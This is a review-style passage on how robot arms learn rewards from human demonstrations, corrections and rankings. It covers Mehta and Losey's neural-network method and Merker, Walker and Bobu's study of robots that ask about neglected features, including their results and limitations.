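In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey replace the feature list with a neural network that scores each state directly. A trajectory's reward is the sum of those scores. The person can lead the arm through the whole task, correct part of a movement or rank several movements.

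The method turns demonstrations, corrections and rankings into comparisons. For a demonstration, the robot makes slightly deformed copies of the person's path and learns to score the original higher. For a correction, it compares the corrected segment with both the segment it replaced and deformed copies of the correction. Rankings already provide pairs. The robot fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs together. It trains three networks separately and averages their scores. When the networks disagree about a pair of trajectories, the robot can ask the person which one is better.

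The comparisons with deformed copies assume that a correction is an improvement and that no small change would improve it further. In the scalar example, the person wants the path lowered by 2 but stops at 1 because of the effort. The robot may then compare 1 with 1.2 and learn that 1 is better, although the person would prefer 1.2.

In simulation, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee either close to a table or clear of a laptop. Each gave six pieces of feedback. Regret was lower when these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings than when they were of only one or two kinds. The method performed about as well as a Bayesian method that already had all the relevant features. These tasks involved simple preferences about position, so they don't show how much feedback a more complicated preference would require.

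The robot also loses the simple linear update. A neural network's gradient depends on all its current weights, so the robot has to repeat its calculations over many comparisons, and training may settle on a poor solution. The perceptron's regret proof no longer applies, because it relies on the learned weights being the sum of all the feature differences, and a network's weights have no such relation to the person's true reward.

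The robot also adapts more slowly. Mehta and Losey's robot retrains after each piece of feedback and uses the new reward on its next attempt, so a push doesn't change the rest of the current movement. Even Bobu and colleagues' linear method couldn't reach the intended 60 updates a second because planning took too long. Their robot ignored further pushes until it had finished replanning.

### Asking about a neglected feature

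Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person hasn't shown how much it matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem in demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at various distances even though they care about the laptop, which looks the same to a robot as not caring about it.

Their model gives each feature its own confidence, β_i:

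P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i Φ_i(ξ)).

If β_i is zero, the demonstrations provide no information about θ_i. A value of 0.5 for β_iθ_i could mean that the person cares a lot but paid little attention, or the reverse.

The robot looks for features whose totals vary widely between demonstrations. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so the robot compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations where a person either attended to that feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the weights, it assigns that feature a high β_i in the new demonstrations and a low β_i in the old ones.

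In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and it could request up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified generally improved the learned reward faster than asking about random ones.

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm. Before each set of demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it would take, or named the neglected feature. The researchers supplied the correct name every time, so the study tested how much an explanation helps but not whether the robot can find the right feature itself. The change in reward is measured as a fraction of the full range of rewards in the test set.

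| Condition | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature produced a small but statistically significant improvement in the reward (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). The researchers had also expected less work for participants and a clear preference for explanations, but found neither.

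Most of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the separate confidence values, the reward also got worse in the explanation condition, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied those values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They argue that only an explanation justifies this weighting, because without one the robot has no information about what the person was attending to.

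A robot can only name a feature it already has, so this method would not help a robot that has no feature for distance to the person. Even a correct name can be ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as possible. Others took it as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the arm closer than they had without the explanation.
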